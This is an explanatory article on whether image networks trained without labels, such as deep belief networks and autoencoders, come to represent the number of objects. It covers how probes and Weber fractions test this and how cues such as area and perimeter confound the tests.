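# Do image models trained without labels learn to represent the number of objects, and how is this tested?

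## What does it mean to say that an image model has learned to represent count?

Numerosity, or count, is the number of separate objects in a scene, whatever their size, shape or position. People and many other animals can judge it roughly at a glance. Since 2012, when Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi published the first such result, researchers have reported that some artificial neural networks acquire a similar sensitivity to count without being told how many objects any picture contains.

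*A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the basic procedure. The researchers generated 50,000 black-and-white pictures, each with between 1 and 50 black squares scattered at random. They trained a network only to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers and then redraw the picture from that list. After training, they froze the network and fitted a formula that estimates the number of squares by multiplying each of the 256 numbers by a fixed weight and adding up the results. On new pictures, the estimate was off by 1.71 squares on average, whereas always answering 25 would give an average error of 12.5.

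The network's representation of a picture contains information about how many objects the picture shows, but so does the original picture file. The network never outputs a number, so saying that it has learned to count goes too far.

### Learning by redrawing

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Training means adjusting the weights. In reconstruction training, the network's encoder turns an image into a latent code, the list of numbers that represents the image inside the model, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. A program compares this output with the original, pixel by pixel, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this over many thousands of images, without using any labels. In the squares experiment,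 the code has 256 numbers and each picture has 65,536 pixels, so the network has to use regularities in the pictures rather than copy every pixel.

Most of the evidence on count comes from three families of reconstruction-trained models.

Deep belief networks are the oldest of these models. They stack several two-layer networks called restricted Boltzmann machines, in which the same connections run in both directions between visible units, which hold the image, and hidden units. *Deep Unsupervised Learning on a Desktop PC*, a primer for cognitive scientists, describes how each machine is trained. The algorithm sets the visible units to an image, computes the hidden activations, runs the connections backwards to produce the network's own version of the image, and adjusts the weights according to the mismatch. The hidden activations then serve as the input for the next machine in the stack.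 *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* (Testolin and Zorzi, 2016) describes such networks as learning to reconstruct their input. It calls this generative learning, as opposed to discriminative learning, which needs a label for every image. Strictly speaking, the algorithm approximates a slightly different goal, which is to make the training images probable under the network's statistical model.

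D'Amato and colleagues used a variational autoencoder. Its encoder produces a small cloud of possible codes for each image, and the decoder has to work from a random draw out of that cloud. The blur limits how much the code can convey. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × |R − C|,

where R measures how much information the code carries about the image, C is a target that the researchers choose, and β sets the penalty for missing the target. The target C is the model's capacity. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A low capacity forces a rough summary of the picture; a high one permits a nearly perfect copy. The error of 1.71 comes from a network with a capacity of 5,000 nats.

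Masked autoencoders are trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each photograph into 196 patches and hid about three quarters of them, leaving 49 for the encoder. The decoder filled in the missing pixels and was scored only on the hidden patches. The researchers hid so many because a single missing patch is easy to guess from its neighbours. After training, they discarded the decoder and gave the encoder whole images. Randomly scattered squares would be difficult for such a model because the visible patches don't show where a square lies if it is entirely hidden. The decoder can at best use how crowded the visible parts are.

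Results from other kinds of network in this literature do not automatically carry over to models trained by reconstruction. A classifier learns from labels such as "dog" or "teapot". A contrastive model needs no labels, but it learns to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops, rather than to reconstruct the image. Two crops of a picture of scattered dots may contain different numbers of dots, so this training could work against a precise count. An untrained network, used as a baseline, has the same architecture as a trained one but random weights. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares untrained networks with classifiers, contrastive models and other label-free networks, none of them trained by reconstruction. In one of its tests, a linear formula applied to the activations of AlexNet, a well-known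 image classifier, picked the image with more dots 85.4% of the time when the network was trained and 84.5% of the time when its weights were random.

### Readouts and how to score them

The formula in the squares experiment is a linear readout, also called a probe. It predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a frozen model's activations, using weights fitted with labels. Suppose a code has only three numbers, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, and the fitted weights are 10, 4 and −5, with a constant of 3. The readout's estimate is then 2 + 6 + 2 + 3 = 13 objects. The weights stay the same for every image. D'Amato and colleagues fitted their readout on 25,000 labelled pictures and tested it on another 25,000, so the experiment uses labels, but only after the network has been trained.

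Mean error is the average absolute difference between predicted and true count. If a readout predicts 5, 9 and 26 for pictures of 4, 10 and 30 squares, its errors are 1, 1 and 4, and its mean error is 2. Very different patterns of error can have the same mean. In the squares experiment, the error was small for small sets and grew steadily with the count, as it does in people.

The Weber fraction describes that proportional pattern by measuring how large a relative difference in count must be before an observer or a readout can detect it. A smaller value means sharper discrimination. D'Amato and colleagues fitted a second linear readout to classify pictures as having more or fewer than 25 squares. They modelled its outputs as if each count N were a noisy value on a logarithmic scale, centred on log N with a spread of w, the Weber fraction. The 5,000-nat network had a w of 0.11. Under this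 model, and with no bias towards either answer, the readout classifies a picture of 28 squares as "more than 25" about 84% of the time. In a network with only 50 nats of capacity, w was 0.39, and the picture must have 37 squares for the readout to be as reliable. A version of the high-capacity network that also received count labels in training reached a w of 0.05 and a mean error of 0.80. Other researchers estimate w from comparisons between two pictures instead of against a fixed number, so values from different studies are only roughly comparable.

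### Why containing the count is trivial

The pixels of a picture already determine how many squares are in it. D'Amato and colleagues relied on this to check pictures that their network had generated. They turned each picture into pure black and white, then counted the connected patches of black with a standard routine that involves no learning.

An encoder cannot improve on this, because everything it computes comes from the image, plus perhaps some random noise. Information theory states the point as the data processing inequality:

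I(count; code) ≤ I(count; image).

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each processing step can preserve or lose information about the count, but cannot add any. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) use a phrase from neuroscience, "decoding from the retina", for the mistake of assuming that a system recognises something because a program can decode it from the system's activity. A sufficiently powerful program could identify the objects in a scene from retinal activity, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects.

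Being able to recover the count from a model's code is especially weak evidence that the model represents number if it was trained to reconstruct images. If a decoder can redraw the picture accurately from the code, then anyone can recover the count by redrawing the picture and counting the objects. Every good autoencoder therefore passes this test, whether or not any part of its code specifically represents number.

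A count also takes little information to record. When all counts from 1 to 50 are equally likely, specifying one takes ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, whereas D'Amato and colleagues estimate that recording the position and size of every square in a 50-square picture takes about 511 nats. Even the 50-nat network therefore had more than enough capacity for an exact count, but its readout missed by 5.08 on average. Training may have used the capacity for other features of the pictures, or the network may have encoded the count in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The mean error alone is not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

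The raw pixels fully contain the count, but a linear formula has great difficulty extracting it. The simplest weighted sum of pixels is the total amount of black, which D'Amato and colleagues held roughly constant in the training pictures, so three squares and thirty squares give about the same sum. Giving some positions more weight than others doesn't obviously help, since a square can land almost anywhere. If the same kind of formula succeeds on the latent code, the encoder has rearranged the information into a form that a linear formula can use. Only a comparison with an untrained network can show whether training is responsible.

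### Four claims of rising strength

Papers on this subject use "represents", "encodes" and "number sense" for findings of very different weight. At least four claims hide behind these words:

1. Some procedure, however complicated, can recover the count from the model's activity.
2. A linear readout can recover it.
3. The readout responds to count and ignores the size, spacing and shape of the objects.
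4. The model itself uses the count in producing its output.

This ladder draws heavily on neuroscience, where researchers have debated the same question about brains. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a response's sensitivity to a feature (it carries information about the feature) from its invariance to other features and from its functionality (later processing uses it). Number is one of the paper's worked examples. Activity in the human and monkey parietal cortex varies with the number of items, and disabling the region impairs judgments of number, but researchers still dispute whether the activity reflects number alone or a combination of number and size.

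The often-used adjectives "spontaneous" and "abstract" change meaning with the strength of the claim about how a model represents count. They mean almost nothing when the claim is only that the count can be decoded, because any faithful copy of the image also makes the count available "spontaneously", and a copy is not abstract.

A successful linear readout of count is informative about the model, because a weighted sum is too simple to do the counting itself. D'Amato and colleagues give this reason for avoiding more complex decoders, which could make up for a poor code by learning a complicated mapping. Another reason to use a weighted sum is that a single unit in the next layer computes one before its nonlinear step. But requiring linearity is a convention. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the steps between layers are mostly nonlinear, so a network may make good use of information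 that a linear probe misses, and Pohl and colleagues doubt that anyone should require linearity in advance.

"Spontaneous" should mean that training without count labels made the count easier to read from the network than it was before training. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, measured this change in a deep belief network whose first layer they had fixed by hand as a set of simple spot detectors. With random weights in the next layer, the Weber fraction was already about 0.35. Training on unlabelled pictures lowered it to 0.20. Only this improvement can be attributed to training, since the starting level comes from the architecture and the readout. Even then, "spontaneous" slightly overstates the result, because the experimenters chose training pictures in which the number of objects was one of the few things that varied.

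Most people would take an abstract number code to be one that ignores size, spacing and shape. The full code of a model trained to reconstruct images cannot ignore these, because the model needs each object's size and position to redraw it. At most, some weighted sum of the code could follow count and nothing else. Zorzi and Testolin tested for this with pairs of pictures in which judging number by total area, contour length or object size would give the wrong answer. When one picture held twice as many objects as the other, accuracy on these pairs rose from 65% before the model was trained to 96% afterward, with a readout trained in the same way both times. Guessing would give 50%.

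The meaning of a test result depends on whether researchers keep the same readout when they change the pictures. If an activation equals the count for small squares and the count plus 5 for large ones, a readout refitted with new weights for each size is perfect on both, but a readout fitted only to small squares overestimates the count by 5 in every picture of large squares. D'Amato and colleagues describe their network's number code as abstract with respect to shape because it also worked for dots, but they refitted the readout for the dots. Their result shows that count is linearly readable for both shapes, but not that the same formula works for both.

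Such tests are needed even when a network's accuracy is high. Cho and colleagues edited the activations of twelve trained networks to change the angle between the directions that encode count and those that encode the proportion of white dots. Wider angles made the readout of one quantity depend less on the other, but accuracy barely changed.

It is hardest to establish that a model uses the count, because that is a claim about cause and effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network trained with labels to count shapes. In its last layers, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from a different picture did not change the network's answer.

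A reconstruction-trained model outputs only a picture. If it uses a count stored in its code, changing that count must change how many objects it generates. If the count is also abstract, the objects' size and spread must stay the same. D'Amato and colleagues came close to this test. They collected the codes of all pictures with a given number of squares, sampled new codes from the same region, and decoded them into pictures. These usually had the right number of squares when the target was small and too few when it was large. But a code that stored each square individually, with no separate record of the total, could produce much the same result.

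## What did the first experiment with reconstruction-trained networks find?

This line of research began with *Emergence of a 'visual number sense' in hierarchical generative models* (Stoianov and Zorzi, 2012), which addressed an old puzzle about perception. A few large objects can cover as much of a scene as many small ones, so the total visible surface doesn't give their number. One prominent theory held that the visual system first rescales every object to a standard size. Another relied on the area that a set of objects occupies, regardless of their individual sizes. Stoianov and Zorzi trained a deep belief network, with neither solution built in, to reproduce pictures of scattered rectangles, and then looked for signs of count inside it.

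The training set consisted of 51,200 unlabelled black-and-white images with up to 32 objects each. In *emergent-visual-number-sense*, the public release of these images, Stoianov describes them as 30 by 30 pixels, with non-overlapping rectangles that together cover 32 to 256 pixels. They range from a single rectangle filling more than a quarter of the image to 32 objects of one pixel each. The set has 200 random images for each combination of 32 object counts and eight total areas, so total area gives no clue to the count.

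### How a deep belief network learns

The network has 900 visible units, one per pixel, followed by 80 hidden units in the first layer and 400 in the second (Zorzi, Testolin and Stoianov, 2013, *Modeling language and cognition with deep unsupervised learning*). It receives each picture as a list of zeros and ones, with no indication of which pixels are neighbours, so it can learn the layout only from which pixels tend to be on together.

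Each pair of adjacent layers forms a restricted Boltzmann machine. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the other, and to none in its own. The units behave like random switches: the weighted sum of a unit's inputs sets the probability that it turns on. The machine assigns an energy to every combination of visible states v and hidden states h,

E(v, h) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ − Σ wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ,

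and the probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E). Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between pixel i and hidden unit j, while b and c express how readily each unit turns on by itself. A positive connection lowers the energy when both of its ends are on, which makes that combination more probable. Training looks for weights that make the training pictures probable.

Doing this exactly would mean letting the machine run freely until its activity reached equilibrium, which takes far too long. The usual shortcut, contrastive divergence, can make do with a single round trip from the picture to the hidden units and back. The algorithm changes each weight by

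Δw = η(v⁺h⁺ − v⁻h⁻),

where the plus signs mark activity in response to the real picture, the minus signs mark activity in the machine's own reconstruction, and η is a small learning rate. Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are both fully on for the real picture, but in the reconstruction the pixel reaches only 0.3 and the hidden unit 0.8. With η at 0.1, the weight grows by 0.1 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.076, and the hidden unit will push that pixel harder next time. If the reconstruction is perfect, the two products cancel and the weight stays as it is.

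Stoianov and Zorzi trained the first layer and then the second. The second layer learned from the activations of the first layer's 80 units, not from pixels, so any information it had about the number of objects had to pass through those units.

### Count in the second layer

The researchers first fitted a regression for each second-layer unit, predicting its activation from the logarithms of count and total area. Some units followed count and barely responded to area, and others did the reverse. Log count accounted for 82% of the variation in the first group's average activity, so going from 4 objects to 8 changes the activity about as much as going from 8 to 16. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of the monkey brain respond similarly. *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models* (2021) reports "summation units" of the same kind, with steadily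 rising or falling responses, in another deep belief network.

The average activity of the count units also barely changed with total area, but this was to be expected, because Stoianov and Zorzi had chosen these units partly for their low sensitivity to area.

A linear classifier that reads the whole second layer is a better test. The researchers used labels to train one to decide whether a picture held more objects than a reference number, either 8 or 16. It was right on 93% of 51,200 new pictures. If the counts in those pictures were spread as evenly as in the training set, always answering "more" would be right 75% of the time for a reference of 8 and 50% of the time for 16. The classifier clearly did better than that, though many of the pictures must have been easy.

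The classifier's accuracy depended on the ratio between the count and the reference. It followed the same curve for both references, so telling 10 from 8 was as hard as telling 20 from 16. This pattern is known as Weber's law, and it also holds for people and animals. The classifier's Weber fraction was 0.15, the same as in a group of human adults.

That match is less close than it appears, as *Numerosity discrimination in deep neural networks* (Testolin, Zou and McClelland, 2020) explains. A person who compares two displays has a noisy impression of both, while the classifier had the easier task of comparing one noisy impression with a fixed number. Stoianov and Zorzi nevertheless used the formula for two noisy impressions, which gives a Weber fraction smaller by a factor of √2. Without that factor, the network's Weber fraction rises from 0.15 to about 0.21, which is still within the usual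 adult range.

### From local contrast to a count

Stoianov and Zorzi also traced the connections that feed the count units, and proposed that the network works as follows:

1. Most first-layer units are centre-surround detectors. Each one responds when a small patch of the picture is brighter than its surroundings, or darker, and responds little to uniform regions. Together the detectors cover the picture evenly.
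2. A few other first-layer units signal total area.
3. A count unit in the second layer receives strong input from the detectors in one part of the picture, so it registers how much local contrast that part contains. A large object has a longer edge than a small one and can set off more detectors, so this sum alone would confuse size with number.
4. The area units inhibit the count unit. The more surface the objects cover, the stronger the inhibition, which offsets the extra contrast due to size.

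What remains is a rough local count that ignores object size, and a readout can add up the local counts across the picture.

Some arithmetic shows why subtracting area helps. Assume, for simplicity, that the detectors' summed activity measures the total perimeter P of the objects. Four squares of 2 × 2 pixels have a total perimeter of 32 and a total area A of 16. Four squares of 4 × 4 pixels have a perimeter of 64 and an area of 64. The perimeter doubles although the count is the same, but P²/(16A) equals 4 in both cases. For any number N of equal squares,

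log N = 2 log P − log A − log 16,

which is a weighted sum with a positive weight on edges and a negative one on area, like the proposed circuit. The formula fails for other shapes. Four bars of 1 × 4 pixels have the same area as the four small squares but a perimeter of 40, and the formula gives 6.25 objects. The real detectors need not follow it exactly. Still, Stoianov and Zorzi themselves stress that their network arrives at its estimate without picking out individual objects, so this kind of error is possible.

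The evidence for the mechanism is fairly good. A linear combination of the average activities of the centre-surround detectors and the area units predicted the average activity of the count units well, and simulations with a simplified mathematical model agreed. A classifier that received only the count units could still compare numbers. Agrillo (2012), in *Once upon a time there was complex numerical estimation*, says that as few as 35 of 400 units are needed, and suggests that animals with very small brains could therefore estimate number too.

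### What emerged, and what learning added

Stoianov and Zorzi called the count units emergent because nobody had specified how the hidden units should respond. The description fits the inhibition by total area especially well, since the rival theory required size correction as a first step, whereas here it appeared through training. The training pictures were less neutral, because their grid design made count and total area vary more systematically than other properties, and encoding both would help a network reproduce the pictures.

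The researchers acknowledged this and asked whether sensitivity to number would also develop when number is a less salient feature of the training data, "such as in natural images". Agrillo listed further simplifications: the pictures were tiny, and at least one pixel always separated the objects, whereas real objects move, overlap and hide one another.

Testolin, Zou and McClelland made the statistics of their training images more natural by replacing the objects in annotated photographs with white rectangles of roughly the same size and position. Most of the resulting pictures contained few objects. Networks trained on them still became sensitive to count, but were less precise than networks trained on the original pictures. *Subitizing with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) used realistic photographs and a different kind of network.

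The 2012 experiment also did not show how much of the result was due to learning, because Stoianov and Zorzi examined only a fully trained network. To address this, Zorzi and Testolin later ran simulations in which they tested the network at intervals as its second layer learned. The first layer consisted of 74 hand-made centre-surround detectors, and the second had 400 units that started with random weights.

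Training mainly made the network rely less on cues other than number. The large improvement came on misleading pairs, where total area, contour length and object size all favour the wrong answer. On equally easy pairs where these cues favour the right answer, the readout was already 99% correct with the random network and 97% correct after training, so a test on these pairs alone would have shown no benefit from training. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of pairs shrank from 34 percentage points to one.

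Training also increased the number of second-layer units that followed count but not total area, from 23 to 62. Most of the increase came from units that responded less as the count increased. To qualify, a unit needed only a regression that explained 10% of its variation, so many of these units may have been quite noisy. Zorzi and Testolin also looked for number-selective units, which respond most to one particular count between 1 and 5, and found 108 before training and 135 after it. Because so many existed before training, such units are weak evidence of learning. Zhang and Wu later criticised the statistics behind similar findings in other networks.

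The labels used to fit the readout also contributed to its accuracy. When the researchers used only 184 labelled pairs of pictures, the readout of the random network still did better than chance, but its accuracy stayed at or below about 62%. The random second layer contained usable information about count, but the readout needed many labelled examples to extract it well.

The network Zorzi and Testolin started from was only partly random, because its hand-made detectors already did the first step of the proposed mechanism. Testolin, Zou and McClelland randomised both layers of a closely related network with the same number of units and found a Weber fraction of about 1.6. It was 0.37 with a trained first layer and a random second one, and roughly 0.2 after full training on the original kind of pictures. These figures leave out the √2 factor, so they translate directly into counts. For a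 readout to be right about 84% of the time against a reference of 8, a picture would need about 40 objects with both layers random, 12 with only the second layer random, and 10 after full training.

Most of the gain in precision therefore comes from learning to detect local contrast, which is useful for reproducing almost any picture. Learning in the second layer adds a smaller gain. Results on Zorzi and Testolin's misleading pairs suggest that it also provides much of the network's resistance to cues other than number.

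### Four control sets and two objections

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues retested the idea with 144 networks in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (2020). They object that the original study treated only total area as a possible confound. A second objection is that the main test pictures resembled the training pictures. D'Amato and colleagues, who include Stoianov and Zorzi, argue that a robust number code should also work on pictures outside the training distribution.

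The 2012 paper partly anticipated both objections with four additional test sets:

| Control set | What Stoianov and Zorzi did | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|
| A | Made every object a 3 × 3 square, whatever the count | 0.13 |
| B | Kept total area at 100 pixels, so that objects shrank as the count rose | 0.14 |
| C | Mixed shapes, sizes and orientations within each picture | 0.14 |
| D | Showed each count at two levels of density | 0.17 |

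They had trained the classifier on the original pictures and mention no retraining for the new sets, so they apparently used it unchanged. That makes this a stricter test than the one D'Amato and colleagues ran on their own network, because they refitted their readouts to each new set of pictures.

Sets A and B do little to answer the second objection, however, because their pictures are close to the training pictures. Eight squares in set A cover 72 pixels and sixteen cover 144, well inside the training range of 32 to 256. The total area in set B, 100 pixels, is close to 96, one of the eight training levels. Set A does change how the properties are related. Total area now rises with the count, which favours the right answer and may be why the Weber fraction is lowest there. Set B is still useful because it shows that the readout works when total area gives no information about the count.

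Sets C and D differ more from the training pictures, which contained only rectangles and, because placement was random, rarely had a few objects packed tightly together. Mixing shapes made almost no difference to the Weber fraction, and varying density raised it slightly. The readout therefore still works when the pictures change somewhat, but all of these changes are modest, and every picture was still limited to the network's 900 black-or-white pixels.

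The first objection is harder to answer, because none of the four sets held total perimeter constant. In set A, each additional square adds 12 pixels of perimeter. In set B, if the objects are roughly square, going from 8 objects to 16 increases the total perimeter from about 113 to 160 pixels. Changing the density in set D moves the objects without changing their perimeters.

Total perimeter alone cannot explain the results. In the original pictures, eight objects could cover from 32 to 256 pixels, and their total perimeter nearly triples over that range. A readout that followed perimeter alone would also have failed Zorzi and Testolin's misleading pairs. But a readout that followed perimeter corrected for area, as in the formula above, would pass most of these tests. The corrected measure equals the count exactly in set A, and in set B too if the objects are square, and density does not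 affect it. Set C comes closest to separating this measure from the count, because elongated shapes have more perimeter for their area, but most of the relation would remain if the mix of shapes were similar at every count. A stricter test would use pictures in which the corrected measure gives the wrong count, for example by comparing a few long, thin bars with a larger number of compact squares.

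## Which simpler image measurements change with the number of objects?

Changing the number of objects in a picture always changes something else too. Extra objects increase the total area and outline length unless all the objects shrink, in which case their size becomes a clue to the number. A readout that tracks one of these simpler measurements can therefore appear to track number. What a network's success means depends on how closely these measurements are related to number in the test pictures, which can be calculated with a little algebra.

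### Every control leaves a cue

Take N equal squares with a total area of A. Each square has an area of A/N, a side of √(A/N) and a perimeter of 4√(A/N). Their total perimeter is therefore

P = N × 4√(A/N) = 4√(AN).

If the total area stays the same, the total perimeter grows with the square root of the count. Researchers can instead hold the size of each square constant, in which case total area and total perimeter both rise in proportion to N. Or they can hold total perimeter constant, in which case total area must fall, because A = P²/(16N). Here is how each method matches 16 squares to a picture of four, with lengths in pixels:

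| Picture | Side | Area of one square | Total area | Total perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 squares | 10 | 100 | 400 | 160 |
| 16 squares, same total area | 5 | 25 | 400 | 320 |
| 16 squares, same size | 10 | 100 | 1,600 | 640 |
| 16 squares, same total perimeter | 2.5 | 6.25 | 100 | 160 |

A common remedy is to mix several kinds of picture in one test. This works against total area, which rises with the number of objects in one of the three cases and falls in another. It works less well against total perimeter, which rises in two cases and stays level in the third. A readout that follows perimeter would do well on two of the three kinds of picture and score at chance on the third, but it would not be systematically wrong on any of them.

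Rearranging the formula gives N = P²/(16A). This is the area-corrected perimeter, which could be mistaken for count in most of the 2012 tests. The number of equal squares therefore can't change if perimeter and area both stay constant.

Squares of different sizes break the tie. If the sides are s₁, s₂ and so on, then P = 4Σs and A = Σs². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums, states that (Σs)² is never greater than N × Σs². It follows that

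P²/(16A) ≤ N,

with equality only when all the squares are the same size. The exact value is N/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the sides divided by their mean. Three squares with sides of 6 have a total area of 108 and a total perimeter of 72. So do nine squares if one has a side of 10 and the other eight have sides of 1. The corrected perimeter is 3 in both cases. Elongated shapes push the measure the other way, so for a mixture of rectangles it can be too high or too low.

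The remaining cues behave similarly:

- **Object size.** The average area of an object is A/N, so it falls as the count rises if total area is constant. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* gives a correlation of −0.89 between object area and log count in pictures of this kind.
- **Convex hull.** This is the region inside a string pulled tight around all the objects. It tends to grow with the count even when the objects land at random in a fixed field. The smallest upright rectangle around N random points in a square covers ((N − 1)/(N + 1))² of the square on average, which is 36% for four points and 78% for 16. The hull lies inside that rectangle and grows in much the same way.
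- **Density.** If the objects occupy a field of area F, their density is N/F. Fixing the field ties density to count, and fixing the density ties the field to count. *Vision senses number directly* (2010), an experiment with human observers, held field area, density and number constant in separate conditions, and the other two quantities always changed together.
- **Brightness.** For white objects on black, average brightness is proportional to total area. The same experiment cancelled this cue by making half the dots white and half black on a grey background. The variation around grey still increases with the total area of the dots.

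### Three independent axes

Researchers cannot remove every cue, but they can vary the cues independently and measure the influence of each. *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense* (DeWind, 2014) describes a widely used method for this, which DeWind and his colleagues published as a journal article in 2015.

An array of equal dots needs only three numbers to describe it: the count N, the area a of one dot and the area F of the field. DeWind replaces the last two with

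Size = a × Na and Spacing = F × F/N.

Size is the area of one dot multiplied by the total area of all the dots. Spacing is the field area multiplied by the field area per dot. At a fixed count, raising Size makes every dot larger, and raising Spacing spreads the dots out. On logarithmic scales, count, Size and Spacing form three perpendicular axes, and equal steps along an axis multiply its value by the same factor.

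Moving along the number axis still changes the area of the dots. If the number of dots quadruples while Size stays constant, the area of each dot halves and the total area doubles. The design splits the unavoidable change between these two measurements instead of confining it to one.

Every other measurement is now a weighted sum of the three axes, apart from constants. Park, Huber and Serences (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, list these weights:

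| Logarithm of | Weight on log count | Weight on log Size | Weight on log Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one dot | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| Total area | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Total perimeter | ¾ | ¼ | 0 |
| Field area | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Field area per dot | −½ | 0 | ½ |
| Share of the field that dots cover | 0 | ½ | −½ |

Count has a weight of ¾ in total perimeter because log perimeter adds half of log count to half of log total area, which itself depends on count. Perimeter's direction is only about 18° from the number axis, compared with 45° for total area, so it is the hardest cue on the list to tell apart from count. Park points out in *Flawed stimulus design in additive-area heuristic studies* that researchers may define Size through perimeter instead. This lowers the weight of count in perimeter to ½ but makes total area vary over a much wider range, so changing the axes shifts the problem without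 removing it.

In the usual task, a person or a readout sees two arrays and picks the one with more dots. The regression models the probability of picking the right-hand array as

Φ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ r₁ + b₂ log₂ r₂ + b₃ log₂ r₃),

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the right-to-left ratios of count, Size and Spacing, and b₀ captures any preference for one side. The function Φ turns a score into a probability: a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 1 gives 84%. DeWind also allows for occasional random guesses. The Weber fraction is 1/(√2 × b₁), so it no longer absorbs errors that come from Size and Spacing.

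DeWind illustrates the model with an imaginary person whose weights are 2.36 for count and 0.5 each for Size and Spacing. When 12 dots appear beside 10 and nothing else differs, this person picks the 12 about 73% of the time. If the array of 10 has twice the Size and twice the Spacing, the person picks the 12 only 35% of the time. The person is equally sensitive to number in both cases, but a test with only the second kind of pair would suggest that they are not sensitive to it.

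Together the three weights define an arrow in the stimulus space. The measurement whose direction lies closest to the arrow best describes what drives the choices. To check that the method can detect a different strategy, Park used only count and Size to reanalyse data collected by Tomlinson, DeWind and Brannon. The arrow was about 8° from the total-area direction for adults who judged total area, and about 1° from the number axis for others who judged number. Of the 20 adults in DeWind's own experiment, 17 relied on number more than on any other measurement, two relied on total perimeter, and one could have used either. All 20 showed some influence from Size or Spacing.

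When the dots in each array are all the same size, the regression cannot distinguish a system that counts from one that computes the corrected perimeter, P²/(4πA), however many pairs of arrays researchers show. In the table, twice the perimeter row minus the total-area row gives this ratio's weights, which are exactly 1 for count and 0 for Size and Spacing, so the ratio changes only with the number of dots.

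### What 144 networks and 40 people relied on

Testolin and colleagues used this stimulus space to compare deep belief networks with people on the same kind of images. They built 12 architectures with different numbers of hidden units and started each from 12 sets of random weights, which gave 144 networks. Each network learned without labels from 65,912 images of 5 to 32 white dots on a black background.

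The researchers then trained a linear readout to pick which of two images had more dots, based on the network's activity for each. The test images had 7 to 28 dots, and Size and Spacing varied over the same fourfold range as count, so none of the three stood out just because it varied more. The researchers tested each network after one pass through the unlabelled images and again after 200 passes. They trained the readout identically both times, so any difference must come from the network's internal code. Forty students did the same task with 300 pairs, each shown for a quarter of a second, and were right 83% of the time on average.

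| | Angle to number | Angle to total perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after 1 pass | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

The readout's choices followed total perimeter more closely than count after one training pass, but followed count more closely after 200. By then, the networks were closer to the number axis than people were. The shift of 11° towards number is substantial because the directions for number and total perimeter are only 18° apart. The weight on count rose with training, and the weights on Size and Spacing fell. Testolin and colleagues found a similar change between four-year-olds and adults in published data on the same task.

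Size or Spacing still had a detectable effect on 35 of the 40 people. As a group, people favoured arrays with wider spacing, while Size had no consistent effect. Both had some influence on every network, even after 200 passes.

The experiment starts with a network that has already had one training pass, so it measures what further training adds. That first pass covers more images than the entire 2012 training set. Architecture, random weights and early learning may all contribute to the result after one pass, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

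A readout trained to compare numbers is trained to extract number, so Testolin and colleagues also examined the hidden activity without a readout. They used the architecture that had done best on the task and showed it 27 kinds of image, combining three levels each of count, Size and Spacing. For each kind, they averaged the deepest layer's activity over ten images, then calculated how different each pair of averages was. If the layer mainly represents count, 7 dots and 28 dots should produce very different activity, and two arrays of 18 dots should produce similar activity whatever their Size and Spacing. The researchers scored how well the pattern of differences matched each candidate measurement, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement.

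After one pass, convex hull matched best at 0.69, followed by total perimeter at 0.52, count at 0.51 and field area at 0.47. After 200 passes, count and total perimeter both scored 0.33 and convex hull scored 0.30, so count had moved up the ranking even though its score had dropped. Testolin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the trained network separates the different measurements better, and report that a linear readout of Size also improved with training.

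That fits the behaviour of the number readout. The similarity analysis uses all of the layer's activity, whereas a readout can use one direction and ignore the rest, so count can become easier to read out even as it accounts for less of the overall activity. But the similarity analysis alone gives little reason to prefer count over perimeter, since the two tie after training. In a separate analysis with the three axes, count had a much larger weight than Size or Spacing at both stages, but a code that followed perimeter would produce the same ordering, because three quarters of perimeter's weight falls on count.

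### Getting a count from contrast

If a network follows the number axis, it must cancel the effect of object size. Two accounts from vision science show how simple processing could do this without first picking out individual objects.

Park and colleagues built an untrained model with a single layer. Its units are centre-surround filters in six sizes, similar to the detectors in the first layer of the 2012 network. Small filters respond more when dots are far apart, and large filters respond more when dots are close together, so the effects of spacing roughly cancel. The sum of the filter responses depends equally on count and Size, so it tracks total area.

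The second step is divisive normalisation, a process common in the brain, in which the activity of neighbouring units divides each unit's response:

Rᵢ = Dᵢ² / (1 + Σ ηᵢⱼDⱼ²).

Here Dᵢ is the original response of unit i, and ηᵢⱼ is a weight that shrinks with the distance between units i and j. A large dot excites more filters than a small one, but those filters also suppress one another more, so the total response to each dot is nearly the same whatever its size. With this suppression, the weight of count in the summed response was 13.7, against 1.5 for Size and 0.8 for Spacing. The 2012 network reached a related solution by subtracting a signal for total area.

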